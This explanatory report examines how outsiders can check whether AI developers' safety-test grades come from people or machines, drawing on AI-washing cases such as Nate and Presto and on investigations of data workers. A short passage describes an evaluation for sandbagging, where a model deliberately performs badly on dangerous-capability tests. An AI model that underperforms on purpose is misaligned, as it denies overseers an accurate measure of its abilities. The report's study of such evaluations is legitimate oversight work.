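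Other results in the summary depend more directly on a grader. Anthropic reports that Opus 5.5 gave harmless replies to single requests slightly less often than Claude Opus 5. A person or a machine had to judge each reply to calculate that rate. Using the same grader for both models helps, but it doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, as the contradictory verdicts on Llama-2 and Llama-3 showed. Readers therefore need to know who or what graded the replies, and how closely those grades match human judgement, to interpret the small difference.

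Anthropic used a more precise phrase in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, "lightweight model-graded evaluation for sandbagging or refusals", which the blogger thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The evaluation used a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from Anthropic's dangerous-capability tests of several versions of the model.

"Model-graded" is better than "automated" because it specifies that a machine did the grading. "Lightweight" is also a fair warning. But the value of the sample depends on STREAM's last item, the comparison with other graders. If a perfect grader found no sandbagging in 1,000 random transcripts, the true rate would very probably be below 0.3%. If the grader recognised only one case in ten, the same result would be compatible with a rate of nearly 3%.

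Descriptions of human work can be just as incomplete. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 refers to crowd workers and data work platforms, which identifies a type of worker and a channel for hiring them. To meet the minimum for STREAM's first item on human graders, a report would also need to give the graders' qualifications and affiliations for each test. Full credit would also require the number of graders.

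The GPT-6 Astra card warns that OpenAI's graders change over time. This warning is unusually useful, but readers can work out which comparisons are unsafe only if every card names the grader and its version. OpenAI does name one of the models that wrote attacks, GPT-Red, even though STREAM has no item for automated attackers. Naming the graders too would meet the minimum for STREAM's first item on automated grading and take almost no effort.

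### What companies disclose about data work

STREAM covers the people who grade tests. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is a broader survey that covers the people who create training data. It scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of how openly each one describes its main model and its business. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40.69 in 2025, which the paper rounds to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

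The fall is partly a result of harder criteria. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, and 55 were new. The group of companies also changed, and only seven submitted their own reports, compared with 14 the year before. The researchers compiled the other six from public sources. Some of the decline is real, because certain companies stopped publishing things they had published before. AI21 Labs, for example, no longer disclosed how much energy it used for training. But the 17-point drop doesn't measure how much more secretive companies became.

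Three of the new indicators concern data workers. They cover a developer's five largest sources of new human-made data, the instructions it gave the workers, and the workers' pay, location and labour protections. Two more cover the sources and purpose of synthetic data, which models produce. A company that met all five indicators would give outsiders a reasonable picture of how it divided the creation of its training data between people and machines.

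Most companies disclosed much less than this. The five indicators belong to a group of 12 on how companies acquire data, and the average score for the group was 31%. IBM met all 12. Midjourney, Mistral and xAI met none, so they disclosed nothing about data workers that met an indicator. OpenAI scored 8%, or one indicator out of 12, so it met at most one of the three on data work. Anthropic scored 25%, or three out of 12.

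Even IBM's full marks don't show who graded its safety tests, because these indicators cover the data used to build a model. Only four of the 13 companies, AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI, both evaluated risks before release and published the results at launch. Only IBM published the code and prompts that an outsider would need to repeat its risk evaluation. For a test with an automated grader, the code and prompts would be more useful than any description of the grader.

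For the 2024 edition of the index, several companies told the researchers that they used no human labour to create training data, and Wan, Klyman and colleagues list these statements among that year's new disclosures. The statements may well be true in a narrow sense, because a company can avoid hiring anyone to create data by reusing data that other firms' workers labelled, or by training on the output of a model that learned from such data. The index rewards companies for disclosing their practices, and its researchers rely on what companies tell them or have already published, without inspecting payrolls.

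They set a good example of how to report a mixture of human and machine work, because they say which model took part, what it did, how it compared with people, and who made the decisions. For the six companies that sent no report, they searched public documents themselves and also ran an agent built on Anthropic's Claude 4. On average, the agent found information that people had missed on 13 indicators per company, and missed information that people had found on eight. It also returned irrelevant material, so people reviewed everything it found. Two members of the team then scored each indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time.

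### Complete reports can still be false

Detailed claims about grading are easier to test than vague ones. In the sample reports that McCaslin and colleagues wrote, five graders work for two full days, spending eight minutes on each question, and three people grade each one. Five people working two eight-hour days have 80 hours, enough for 600 gradings, or 200 answers graded three times. If a report with those figures claimed that people had graded 2,000 answers, an outside reader could tell that something was wrong. Naming the expert network also gives investigators a place to start tracing the graders, and naming the model and publishing the prompt allows someone to rerun the grading.

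Developers have an incentive to stay vague to avoid this kind of exposure, and STREAM is voluntary. Some laws now require certain disclosures, which changes the consequences of staying silent or lying. Correcting an honest mistake should be easier. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a later reporting framework, includes a way for developers to publish corrections after a report comes out, which STREAM's 28 items lack.

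None of this shows whether a consistent account is true. McCaslin and colleagues state that a report can meet the standard even if the tests it describes are highly flawed, as long as readers have enough information to see the flaws. That reasoning works for a flaw the developer describes, such as using too few graders, but not for a false statement about who the graders were. McCaslin and colleagues cite Volkswagen's manipulation of diesel emissions tests as a reason to want better reporting, but a company that manipulates a test can still complete every item on a reporting form.

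Under attestation, an outsider confirms only details that the developer withholds. A claim that the developer publishes, such as "a model graded every answer", can earn full credit without outside confirmation. Reed and colleagues sent their scores to the companies, which helped them find places where they had misread a report. But if staff had secretly corrected an automated grader's marks, that step would not have revealed it, because only the company's own people could have pointed out the error.

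## How has hidden human labour been uncovered in products sold as automated?

The best-documented cases of hidden human labour, where a company presents people's work as a machine's, come from consumer products. Journalists and regulators have looked into a shopping app, a drive-through ordering system, a voicemail service and Amazon's checkout-free shops, relying heavily in each case on people or records inside the company.

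### Nate

Nate was a New York start-up whose app promised to buy anything from any online shop with a single tap. For a pair of trainers, the app would supposedly choose the size, enter the address and card details, and confirm the order. Nate's founder, Albert Saniger, raised more than $40 million from investors after telling them that AI did this work.

In April 2025, federal prosecutors charged Saniger with securities fraud and wire fraud. In *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that Nate's automation rate was "effectively zero" and that hundreds of contractors in a Philippine call centre completed the purchases by hand. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what companies tell investors, sued him at the same time. He has pleaded not guilty, so the details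 below are the government's account unless another source is named.

According to the SEC's *Complaint* (2025), an employee of a venture capital fund asked Saniger in February 2020 how often a human needed to get involved. He replied that, looking at "the automation piece only", the success rate ranged from 93% to 97%, and was above 99% on the sites Nate's customers used most. The SEC alleges that people were completing virtually every order at the time.

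The phrase "the automation piece only" could exclude every order that the software never attempted. If the software attempted 100 of 10,000 orders and completed 95, its success rate would be 95%, but the automation rate would be under 1%. The investor needed to know what share of all orders the software had completed without human help.

The same employee tried the app before the fund invested, and the purchase went through, but a completed order looks the same whether a program or a contractor filled in the form. Speed might have revealed more, because Saniger had told another fund that an order took ten seconds on average, and the SEC alleges that manual processing took much longer. But he also allegedly kept engineers on standby during demonstrations and gave them a "VIP" list of potential investors' email addresses, so that staff could complete those people's orders quickly. An investor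 who had ordered under an unfamiliar name would have had a better chance of noticing a delay.

Most of Nate's employees couldn't have corrected the claim. The SEC alleges that Saniger told the automation engineers not to report their progress to other staff. Prosecutors allege that he also restricted access to the company's "automation rate dashboard", calling the data a trade secret. In June 2021, an employee who worked on automation told him in a Slack message that the rate was "essentially zero". That month Nate finished raising about $34 million, and Saniger sold $3 million of his shares.

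The technology news site The Information first raised doubts publicly in June 2022. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* recounts that the site's sources put the share of transactions Nate handled manually in 2021 at between 60% and 100%. This range is compatible with the prosecutors' figure, though it looks more generous. The SEC alleges that in the autumn of 2021 Nate began using bots, simple programs that work only on websites they have been set up for. People may have handled nearly everything before then and somewhat less afterwards.

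Saniger then told people that Nate used humans for a few purposes, including purchases in certain "edge cases", according to the law firm Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026). Nate failed to raise its next funding round and closed in January 2023. The criminal charges came more than two years later.

As of June 2026, Quinn Emanuel described both cases as in their early stages. The court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions in the criminal case and a status conference for November 5. The firm calls the criminal case the first about false AI claims to head for trial instead of a settlement. The Slack message and the dashboard are strong evidence if they are as the government describes them, but no jury has heard Saniger's answer.

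### Presto

Presto Automation sold restaurants a system called Presto Voice that took spoken orders at drive-throughs. The company, which listed on Nasdaq in September 2022, claimed in five SEC filings between October 2022 and May 2023 that the product eliminated human order taking.

The SEC's *In the Matter of Presto Automation Inc* (2025), an order that settled the agency's case, describes how Presto's ordering system worked. Software transcribed the customer's speech for a worker, often in the Philippines or India, who typed the order into the restaurant's system. Software then read the confirmation back to the customer. The first version of Presto's own technology needed a worker for every order. A more advanced version, which Presto began to pilot in June 2023, needed one about 70% of the time.

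Presto reported "non-intervention" rates above 95%, but it counted an intervention only when the restaurant's own staff stepped in. An order typed entirely by a contractor in Manila therefore counted as a non-intervention, so the rate could be 95% even if no orders were automated.

Executives knew that this could mislead people. In October 2022, one warned colleagues against mentioning an "automation rate" to customers because it implied that nobody was supervising. In January 2023, another objected that Presto was quoting 95% to investors without telling them that "AI is doing NONE of the work".

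Presto also obscured the source of its technology. Until September 2022, every Presto Voice unit in commercial use ran on technology from another company, Hi Auto. Presto published completion rates of 95% to 99% for those units, using figures from Hi Auto that it had not independently verified.

Presto corrected its claims only after learning that the SEC was investigating. On October 11, 2023, it disclosed that off-site workers entered and checked orders, but gave no number. On November 17, it said that "over 70%" of orders needed a person. On December 14, it explained that the 70% applied only to the few restaurants piloting the newer version, and that the figure at most other locations was 100%. If one order in ten had come from a pilot restaurant, people would have handled 97% of all orders, so "over 70%" would have been literally true but would have led most readers to picture a much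 smaller number.

Gizmodo's *The Secret Behind AI Drive-Thrus* then compared the figure in the November filing with Presto's claim in August that it took over 95% of orders "without any human intervention". According to the SEC, a financial analyst who covered the company didn't know how much of the work people did until reading that filing. The agency doesn't explain in its order what prompted the investigation.

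Under the mild settlement, Presto neither admitted nor denied the findings and paid no fine. The SEC took the company's poor finances into account. The law firm White & Case, in *Evolution of AI washing enforcement*, contrasts this with the criminal charges against Nate's founder a few months later over similar conduct. Presto's business survived under a group of investors who had bought its assets in December 2024 and put in $18 million, as Mira (2025) reported in *Presto Automation Transitions to Presto Phoenix*.

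### SpinVox

Nate and Presto allegedly made false statements, but a company can also mislead people with vague ones. SpinVox, a British company, turned voicemail into text messages. Mobile Industry Review (2009) quoted its website, which described a system that combined artificial intelligence with voice recognition and could "call on human experts for assistance". That wording would be accurate whether people transcribed one message in a hundred or 99.

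In July 2009, the BBC's technology correspondent, Rory Cellan-Jones, reported claims that low-paid call-centre staff in South Africa and the Philippines transcribed most of the messages handled by SpinVox's voice-to-text service. The Fonecast's *SpinVox hit by ‘revelations’ about voice-to-text conversion* (2009) noted that this surprised few people in the mobile industry, and that SpinVox had never explicitly claimed that computers did the conversion.

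Several other clues that SpinVox used human transcribers had been available. It had bought a New Zealand firm with a patent on using people to transcribe voice messages in real time. A reporter for the news site mocoNews learned in an interview with SpinVox's founder, Christina Domecq, that there was "a lot of human transcription". A customer argued in a blog post titled *SpinVox* that anyone who used the service for a day could see that people were behind it. The customer also reported that transcripts had become slower that year and contained more blanks and wild guesses, and that call-centre staff in Egypt had spoken out.

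None of these clues shows what share of the messages people transcribed. A slow transcript full of blanks may come from an overworked typist or an overloaded program. The interview and the patent are better evidence that people were part of the system, but SpinVox had already admitted that.

According to The Fonecast, SpinVox responded with statements and, when the BBC persisted, invited technology enthusiasts to a demonstration. A demonstration like this can prove that software is able to transcribe a message, but the dispute was over how often it did so on an ordinary day, which only SpinVox's own processing records could have shown.

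### Just Walk Out

Amazon's Just Walk Out shops let people take goods from the shelves and leave without visiting a till. Cameras and sensors track what each shopper takes, and Amazon charges them afterwards.

The Information reported that more than 1,000 people, mainly in India, worked on Amazon's Just Walk Out checkout system, and that in 2022 they had to review about 700 of every 1,000 sales. Amazon's internal target was reportedly 50 reviews per 1,000 sales. Ohio State University's *How does Just Walk Out know what I'm buying?*, a blog post that reproduces a USA Today article, also records Amazon's responses. The company had confirmed that it used human moderators but declined to say how many. After the story spread widely in April 2024, a spokesperson called the idea that reviewers watched shoppers live from India "misleading and inaccurate".

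This denial doesn't contradict the original report, because the staff in India could have reviewed 70% of sales from recordings after the shoppers had left. Amazon also said that its staff mostly labelled video to train the system and checked only a small minority of visits. That does conflict with the 70% figure, unless the system had improved a great deal since 2022 or the two counts included different work. For example, a recording of a purchase that a worker labelled to train the model might be included in the 70% as a review, while Amazon counted it as training. Amazon hasn't published the share of bills that a person corrected, which would be more useful than either number.

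According to the trade-press report *Amazon denies 'Just Walk Out' tech relies on humans watching on CCTV*, Amazon was moving the technology from large grocery shops to smaller ones at the time. The publicity doesn't seem to have put buyers off at first. Fortune (2024) reported that Amazon had sold the system to around 140 third-party shops and concession stands, and the executive it interviewed expected to double the number of stores that year. A stadium that wants shorter queues has little reason to care who checks the bill, but Nate's investors cared a great deal because the company's value depended on handling more orders without hiring more people for each one.

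### Builder.ai, where the popular story was disputed

Builder.ai was a London company that made apps for businesses and advertised an AI assistant named Natasha. After it became insolvent in May 2025, social media posts and news stories spread the claim that Natasha was really 700 engineers in India pretending to be an AI.

Gergely Orosz, who writes the software newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer, spoke to former Builder.ai engineers and reported that this was wrong. They said the company did use hundreds of developers, but to write software for its customers, as many firms do. A much smaller team had built a real tool that used language models to generate code.

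People probably believed the story partly because of the company's history. In 2019, when it was called Engineer.ai, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing current and former staff, that the company exaggerated how much of its work AI did. That doesn't prove that anyone impersonated a chatbot in 2025. The former engineers may also have wanted to protect their reputations, although they could describe the work in detail and most people repeating the story had no direct knowledge of it.

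The mistake was to treat a large workforce as proof of what that workforce did, and it would be easy to repeat with safety testing. Anthropic discloses that crowd workers do some of its safety evaluations. If the company described a particular test as automated, a reporter who found those workers would still need evidence that they had graded that test.

### Which evidence worked

Internal measurements were the most useful evidence, because companies need accurate numbers to run a service even when they give investors inaccurate ones. Nate had an internal dashboard, and Presto's executives argued in writing about what to call their rate. Amazon reportedly had a target for manual reviews, and anyone who knew both the target and the result could tell how far the system fell short.

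Insiders revealed much of this hidden labour, but often slowly. SpinVox was five years old when the BBC reported on it. Nate's app had been public for almost two years before The Information's article, though hundreds of people were allegedly typing in the orders. Exact figures for Presto appeared in public filings only after an investigation had begun.

Outsiders could have tested the services for human limits. They could have placed orders when it was 4 a.m. in Manila or during a Philippine public holiday, or checked whether a storm or power cut there slowed checkouts in New York. Call centres work in shifts and can have back-up sites, so a lack of delays would have been weak evidence of automation.

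Manual processing is harder to hide during a sudden rush of orders. Suppose Nate had 200 contractors on duty, each needing three minutes per order. If an investor had arranged 500 orders from unfamiliar accounts at once, the last would have finished about nine minutes later, compared with the ten seconds Saniger had claimed. Buying 500 cheap items would have cost far less than the $4 million that each of two funds invested in 2020. A delay could have had an innocent cause, such as a shortage of computers, but it would have justified asking to see the order logs.

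### Why safety grading is harder to check

There is no public case of a leading AI developer passing off human safety grading as automated. This is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because most of the methods that exposed these other cases don't work for safety grading.

Outsiders can't measure how quickly a developer grades its tests, because they aren't waiting for the result as drive-through customers would be, and the developer may publish it weeks later in a model report. They also can't overload the grader, because they can't submit work to it. Some companies let the public use a safety classifier that they also use in their own tests, so anyone can check its speed and accuracy. But this doesn't reveal whether staff changed its verdicts before the company published them.

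Safety grades are also recorded only in the developer's own database, so no outside party has a copy. Each Nate order, by contrast, left a record with an online shop, which could in principle have examined how the buyer moved through its checkout page.

Hidden grading would also need far fewer people, since 25 could grade 10,000 transcripts in a week. Asking how many staff a company employs might have exposed SpinVox, but 25 graders would not stand out in a company with thousands of employees. They might all be permanent staff with a financial stake in the company's success, and they would be much less likely to include someone who talks to a reporter than several hundred contractors working for years.

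Nate's investors lost tens of millions of dollars, which gave prosecutors identifiable victims. If a developer publishes correct grades but misrepresents whether people or machines gave them, the people it misled may never notice or lose any money, so few people outside the company would have a reason to complain.

Insiders and internal records could still expose a false claim. A well-designed grading system would store the machine's original verdict, the final verdict, and the name of anyone who changed it. A leaked copy of those records would be better evidence than Nate's Slack message, because it would cover every grade instead of summarising them in two words. But if the system overwrites the originals, even an honest employee may not be able to work out how many verdicts people changed.

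Outsiders can also ask better questions than Nate's and Presto's investors did. For each test, they could ask a developer how many of the published grades a person saw before publication, and how many a person changed. They should specify that "a person" includes contractors and the staff of other firms, since Presto left its off-site workers out of its count. They should also ask about all the grades, not only those the automated grader completed, to avoid an answer like the one Saniger gave about "the automation piece". A developer could still lie, but it would have to put a specific false number in writing, which fraud law could punish if investors relied on it.

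## How do investigators find the people behind safety labels?

An outsider who doubts a developer's answers can look for the people who would have done the grading. Journalists, sociologists, unions and privacy campaigners have been tracing AI data workers for years, mostly to expose low pay and distressing conditions. They rarely set out to test claims about automation, but the same methods could be used for that.

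In *The Trainer, the Verifier, the Imitator* (2020), the sociologists Paola Tubaro, Antonio Casilli and Marion Coville sort these workers by what they do. Trainers produce or label the data a model learns from. Verifiers check a model's output. Imitators do work that customers believe a machine does, as Nate's contractors allegedly did when they typed in orders by hand.

Only imitation directly contradicts a claim that grading was automated, since a classifier's grades are still automated if trainers labelled the examples it learned from. Verifiers are harder to categorize. A careful developer would want people to check a sample of a machine's grades, but people who correct every grade become imitators if the developer still calls the grading automated.

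Workers may not know whether they are imitating a machine or training one. In *Behind the Face of AI*, a short comic, Clara and B (2026) describe working in France as human chatbots for a large social media company. They got the work through Outlier, a platform that belongs to the data company Scale AI. They were imitators if members of the public thought they were talking to a machine, and trainers if the company wanted sample conversations for a model to learn from. They might have typed exactly the same words in either case.

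### Job advertisements and workers' groups

Investigators often start with recruitment, because an intermediary (an outsourcing firm or platform that supplies data workers to a developer) has to advertise for people even if it keeps its client secret.

Dias (2026) spent a year mapping data work platforms for *Data Work Is Too Secretive. Big Tech Should be Held Accountable*. Listings on these platforms commonly leave out the final client and give the project a nickname. One project, "Spoofy Doo", paid people in Egypt $50 to record videos that imitated security camera footage. It appeared on the platform of Telus, and Google is one of Telus's biggest clients, but Dias could not find out who had ordered the videos.

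Job advertisements can also give a poor idea of the work. Outlier's site invites people to "Become the expert that AI learns from". *Porn, dog poo and social media snaps* (Down, 2026) reports that workers for its parent company described combing Instagram accounts and transcribing pornographic soundtracks. An investigator who searched job sites for "safety grader" would therefore miss many of the people who do such work.

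Dias learned more by contacting workers directly and joining the online groups where they help each other with tasks. She found that Brazilians were checking posts and advertisements for Meta through Appen, another large intermediary, for about $0.10 each. Some of them used ChatGPT for the answers, so finding a data worker doesn't prove that a person made the label.

Workers take a risk by talking, because confidentiality agreements usually forbid it. Appen's terms, for example, warn workers not to discuss confidential information in outside groups. In *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers*, Arends (2026) interviewed a woman she calls Grace, who worked on Meta's AI products in Nairobi for the outsourcing firm Sama. In February 2026 a Swedish newspaper reported on intimate footage captured by Meta's smart glasses. Grace said managers then tried to find out who had leaked the information.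 In April Sama announced more than 1,000 redundancies after Meta ended the work, and Grace said staff were told that the newspaper story was the reason. Neither company replied to Arends.

AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers* describes a black market in European accounts for AI training work, so the person named on an account may not have done the tasks and, even if honest, may be the wrong witness. Investigators therefore try to support testimony with documents.

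### The Sama investigation

*OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME magazine investigation, is the fullest public account of people labelling safety data for a leading developer. GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, was prone to violent, sexist and racist remarks, and OpenAI needed labelled examples to train a program to detect such text. From November 2021, it sent tens of thousands of passages to Sama's workers in Kenya to label. Some of the passages described child sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide in graphic detail.

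Perrigo reviewed hundreds of pages of internal documents from both companies, including payslips, and interviewed four Sama employees who had worked on the project. All four spoke anonymously because they feared for their livelihoods.

The documents showed that OpenAI had signed three contracts in late 2021, worth about $200,000 in total. Sama split around three dozen workers into three teams, one each to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI agreed to pay Sama $12.50 an hour. Most workers were junior labellers on a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings ($170) a month, plus about $70 because the material was explicit, and commission for speed and accuracy. Perrigo put their take-home pay at $1.32 to $1.44 an hour. The more senior analysts who checked their labels could earn up to $2 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour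 at the time.

Sama disputed several of these details, saying workers could earn between $1.46 and $3.74 an hour after tax and that the $12.50 also had to cover infrastructure, benefits and supervisors. All four employees said the work had left them mentally scarred and that counselling sessions were rare and unhelpful. Sama replied that licensed therapists were available at any time. OpenAI said it had set no productivity targets and that Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support. It also said it had understood that workers could refuse tasks without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

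The two sides also disagreed about labeling speed, which affects how far to trust the labels. Three employees said that Sama expected them to label 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said 70. A worker would have just over two minutes per passage at 250 and nearly eight at 70. Some passages ran to well over 1,000 words, which would take most people at least four minutes to read.

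In one of the documents, a worker labelling a story in which a character's consent was ambiguous also asked OpenAI's researchers whether it counted as sexual violence. Perrigo found no reply in the document, and OpenAI declined to comment. If she had to decide for herself, the detector was trained on her own judgment of what the label meant.

Sama cancelled its work for OpenAI in February 2022, eight months early, because the material was traumatic. That month it had also started a separate pilot project, collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of them illegal under US law. According to a billing document, Sama delivered a sample of 1,400 images. Some were labelled "C4", OpenAI's internal code for child sexual abuse. OpenAI said that labelling harmful images was necessary to make its tools safer, but did not say what these images were for.

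OpenAI itself confirmed in its reply that Sama's employees had contributed to a tool for detecting toxic content, which it later built into ChatGPT, and that their work had helped remove such content from training data. The workers could describe what they had labelled, but they could not see what OpenAI did with it afterwards.

Companies don't always confirm what workers say. When the labour rights group Equidem reported on abuses in data labelling and content moderation, OpenAI said it had investigated and found no evidence for the claims, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Without records like those Perrigo obtained, outsiders can do little to settle such a dispute.

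Investigators can also use the contracts to estimate how much human labour OpenAI had bought. At $12.50 an hour, $200,000 pays for 16,000 hours, or roughly eight people working for a year. That is probably an upper limit, because Sama stopped early. The estimate doesn't show what share of the detector's human labelling Sama did, because OpenAI doesn't name its outsourcing firms and Perrigo could not establish whether others had labelled data for it.

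Perrigo calls this "hidden human labor", meaning that the public rarely hears about it. He doesn't allege that OpenAI passed the labels off as a machine's work. In the sociologists' terms, the Kenyan workers were trainers, and the filter could run without them afterward. OpenAI could have accurately called it an automated filter while the workers remained unknown.

Some of the workers later gave up their anonymity. Richard Mathenge, who had worked on the ChatGPT project, went public in May 2023 as one of 150 African AI workers who voted to form a union. Perrigo reported in a later profile that in July 2023 Mathenge and three former colleagues petitioned Kenya's parliament to investigate how big technology companies outsource work in the country. Named witnesses are more useful than anonymous ones because a parliamentary committee or a court can question them.

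### Google's raters and their guidelines

In September 2025, the Guardian published Varsha Bansal's investigation of the people who rate Google's AI products. Bansal interviewed ten current and former employees of GlobalLogic, a contractor owned by the Japanese conglomerate Hitachi. Casilli (2025) reproduced the investigation on his site in *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I'm Even Mentioned in It)*.

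One rater, Rachael Sawyer, is a technical writer from Texas. A recruiter approached her on LinkedIn in 2024 about a job as a "writing analyst". Eventually, all she did was flag violent and sexually explicit material produced by Gemini, Google's chatbot. Another rater read a prompt and two sample answers, chose the answer that better followed the guidelines, and marked any violations. Her "sensitivity tasks" included the question "when is corruption good?".

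These people were verifiers, and some of their work was safety grading in the ordinary sense. Google acknowledged them, telling the Guardian that their ratings were "one of many aggregated data points" for measuring how well its systems work and did not directly affect its models. That statement leaves open whether the ratings ever counted towards a published safety score.

The interviews also show how raters reached agreement, which a model report would probably reduce to one number. When two raters disagreed, they held a consensus meeting. One worker said that in practice the more domineering rater bullied the other into changing the answer. Agreement measured after such meetings would be close to 100% and would mean very little.

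One rater's time limit for each task also fell from 30 minutes to 15, and in that time she had to read, fact-check and rate about 500 words. In December 2024, Google told contractors to stop skipping prompts outside their expertise, according to a TechCrunch report that Bansal cites. Instead, they had to rate the parts they understood and add a note about the rest.

The Guardian also saw new guidelines that GlobalLogic sent its raters in April 2025. Under these, repeating hate speech, harassment or sexually explicit material no longer counted as a safety violation, provided the model had not generated it. Google said its policies on hate speech had not changed. But in December 2024 it had added an exception to its published rules for content whose benefits to the public substantially outweigh the harm.

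A leaked guideline is unusually good evidence because outsiders can compare its date and definition with a published report. If 50 of 1,000 replies broke the old rules, and 20 of those only repeated a slur from the user, a new guideline allowing such repetition would cut the violation rate from 5% to 3% without any change to the model. An outsider who saw a published score drop at the same time would have reason to ask whether GlobalLogic's raters had produced the score. The timing would not be proof, because an automated grader with updated instructions would show the same drop.

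Headcount is less helpful because it can show that people could have graded a test by hand, but not whether they did. According to the workers, GlobalLogic began with 25 specialist "super raters" in 2023 and increased them to almost 2,000, and layoffs in 2025 cut the total number of raters to about 1,500. At 15 minutes a task, 1,500 people could rate 48,000 replies in an eight-hour day, so they could have graded a typical safety test in a morning.

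### Surveys and maps of the supply chain

A union can reach workers whom a reporter would struggle to find. The Communications Workers of America, whose members include the Alphabet Workers Union, carried out *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* with the campaign group TechEquity. The study combines a survey of 160 data workers in the United States with 15 longer interviews.

The median worker earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. Two-thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30% of respondents were paid for that time. A developer that calculated its automation rate from paid hours would omit most of this waiting time. The survey is also relevant to quality, since 87% said they were regularly given tasks without adequate training.

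These percentages may not hold for data workers in general, because the union wants to organise the people it surveyed and dissatisfied workers are probably more likely to respond. The survey is better evidence that such conditions exist in the United States than of how common they are. It was designed to measure working conditions, so it also provides little evidence about particular safety tests.

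To connect workers with developers, investigators have to work out which intermediaries serve which companies. Silva did this in *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, a March 2026 report for SOMO, a Dutch research centre that investigates multinational companies. She found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together use at least 30 intermediaries. Amazon appeared to use 18, and Google and Microsoft 15 each.

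Silva used only public sources, such as news reports, trade union statements and the companies' own publications, and she says the result is likely incomplete. When SOMO contacted the companies before publication, Scale AI did not confirm that it worked for Amazon. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the five developers.

The map also changes over time. Google ended its contract with Appen in 2024, so a worker who rated Google's models there in 2023 can't tell investigators who graded a test in 2026. Google also announced that it would drop Scale AI after Meta agreed in June 2025 to buy 49% of that company.

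Another difficulty is that many intermediaries must serve several developers, since Amazon, Google and Microsoft account for 48 links to intermediaries but Silva found only about 30 intermediaries in all. Appen, for instance, works for all five developers except Google, according to Dias. A worker who knows only that she works for Appen could be labelling data for Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia or a client outside the study.

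### Court files and requests for personal data

Lawsuits can make public records that companies would not otherwise publish. The SEC's complaint against Nate's founder, for example, quotes internal messages. Data workers mostly sue over pay and employment status, and those cases depend on records of who worked when and for whom.

Such cases often end before much becomes public. Scale AI has reportedly settled lawsuits by workers who alleged that it had underpaid them and wrongly treated them as contractors under Californian law (The National, *An Oxford Economics report says that AI data annotators are a 'key enabler of AI growth'*, 2025). Silva notes that Google and Meta have told courts that the workers were employed by the intermediary, not by them. That defence concerns who is responsible for the workers, and a company can make it without denying that they worked on its products.

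Workers in Europe can also use the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives people the right to a copy of the personal data that a company holds about them. Outlier states in its *Privacy Policy* that it may know that a worker completed a task for one of its customers. A full answer to an access request might therefore include a list of tasks with dates, and perhaps project names. If a few hundred workers pooled the answers they received, they could see which projects had grown just before a new model came out.

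On October 27, 2026, the Austrian privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI, one each in France, Italy and the Netherlands and two in Austria. In *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, noyb says it worked with the French legal group Intérêt à Agir, the research group DiPLab and the technical investigators at Reversing.Works. According to noyb, more than 900,000 freelancers work through Outlier.

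Four workers asked Outlier for their data between December 2025 and May 2026 and none received an answer, according to the complaints described in The Straits Times' *Privacy group files complaints against Scale AI over alleged worker surveillance*. SocialMag's *IA : cinq plaintes en Europe visent la surveillance des travailleurs d'Outlier* reports that the French complainant also asked Persona, the company that checks workers' identities, and got only an acknowledgement. This may be common. A separate noyb headline says companies fail to properly answer 83.5% of access requests, though noyb campaigns on the subject and isn't a neutral source.

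Most of the complaints concern surveillance. They allege that up to 19 trackers on the platform recorded workers' keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. DiPLab found that the recorded data could be turned into a video replay of a whole work session. The complainants object to the recording as a breach of privacy, but it would also be excellent evidence of who did the work, because a replay could show whether a worker wrote a label from scratch or corrected one made by a machine.

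The next day, Scale AI called the claims "unfounded and inaccurate" and said that workers had been told of its practices and had consented. In the same reply, reported in The Straits Times' *Scale AI rejects claims it illegally surveils AI-training workers*, a spokesperson said that some projects use a separate tool, which workers switch on themselves, to record time spent and screen activity. So detailed records exist for at least some projects, whatever regulators decide about the trackers.

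The complaints don't connect any worker to a particular safety test. noyb names Meta, OpenAI, xAI, Google, Anthropic and the US government as Scale AI's best-known customers, but that list covers the whole company, so a freelancer on Outlier could have worked for any or none of them. The Google entry may also be out of date.

### From a worker to a particular test

Suppose a developer reports that a model graded all 10,000 transcripts in its September test, and a rater tells a reporter that she spent August marking a chatbot's replies about bombs as safe or unsafe. The developer's claim is false only if people like her supplied or changed the grades it published as the model's. She may instead have been labelling a sample so that the developer could check its automated grader, producing examples to train the next one, or rating conversations from a product already on sale. If she knew the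 project only by a nickname, she may have been working for a different developer.

Her account does justify more precise questions, and she could answer some of them without knowing her client's name.

A reporter could ask a labeller whether her screen showed a model's verdict and whether she could change it. If she saw no verdict, she was probably labelling independently, as people do when they label a sample to check a grader. If she saw one and could overrule it, she was reviewing the machine's work, and the reporter could then ask whether she saw every transcript or only the flagged ones.

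The number of labels people produced can also help show what the labels were for. Checking a grader usually takes only a few hundred. If ten raters each marked 32 replies a day for 20 working days, they produced 6,400 labels. That is far more than a check needs and nearly enough to cover the whole test, but it would also be normal for training a classifier.

A rater might be able to identify a test from the wording of its requests. If the developer took them from a public list such as AdvBench, she might find several unusual ones she remembered there. Private test questions would be harder to match, and copying them out could breach her confidentiality agreement. Even an exact match would only link her to the test, without proving that her ratings were used in the published results.

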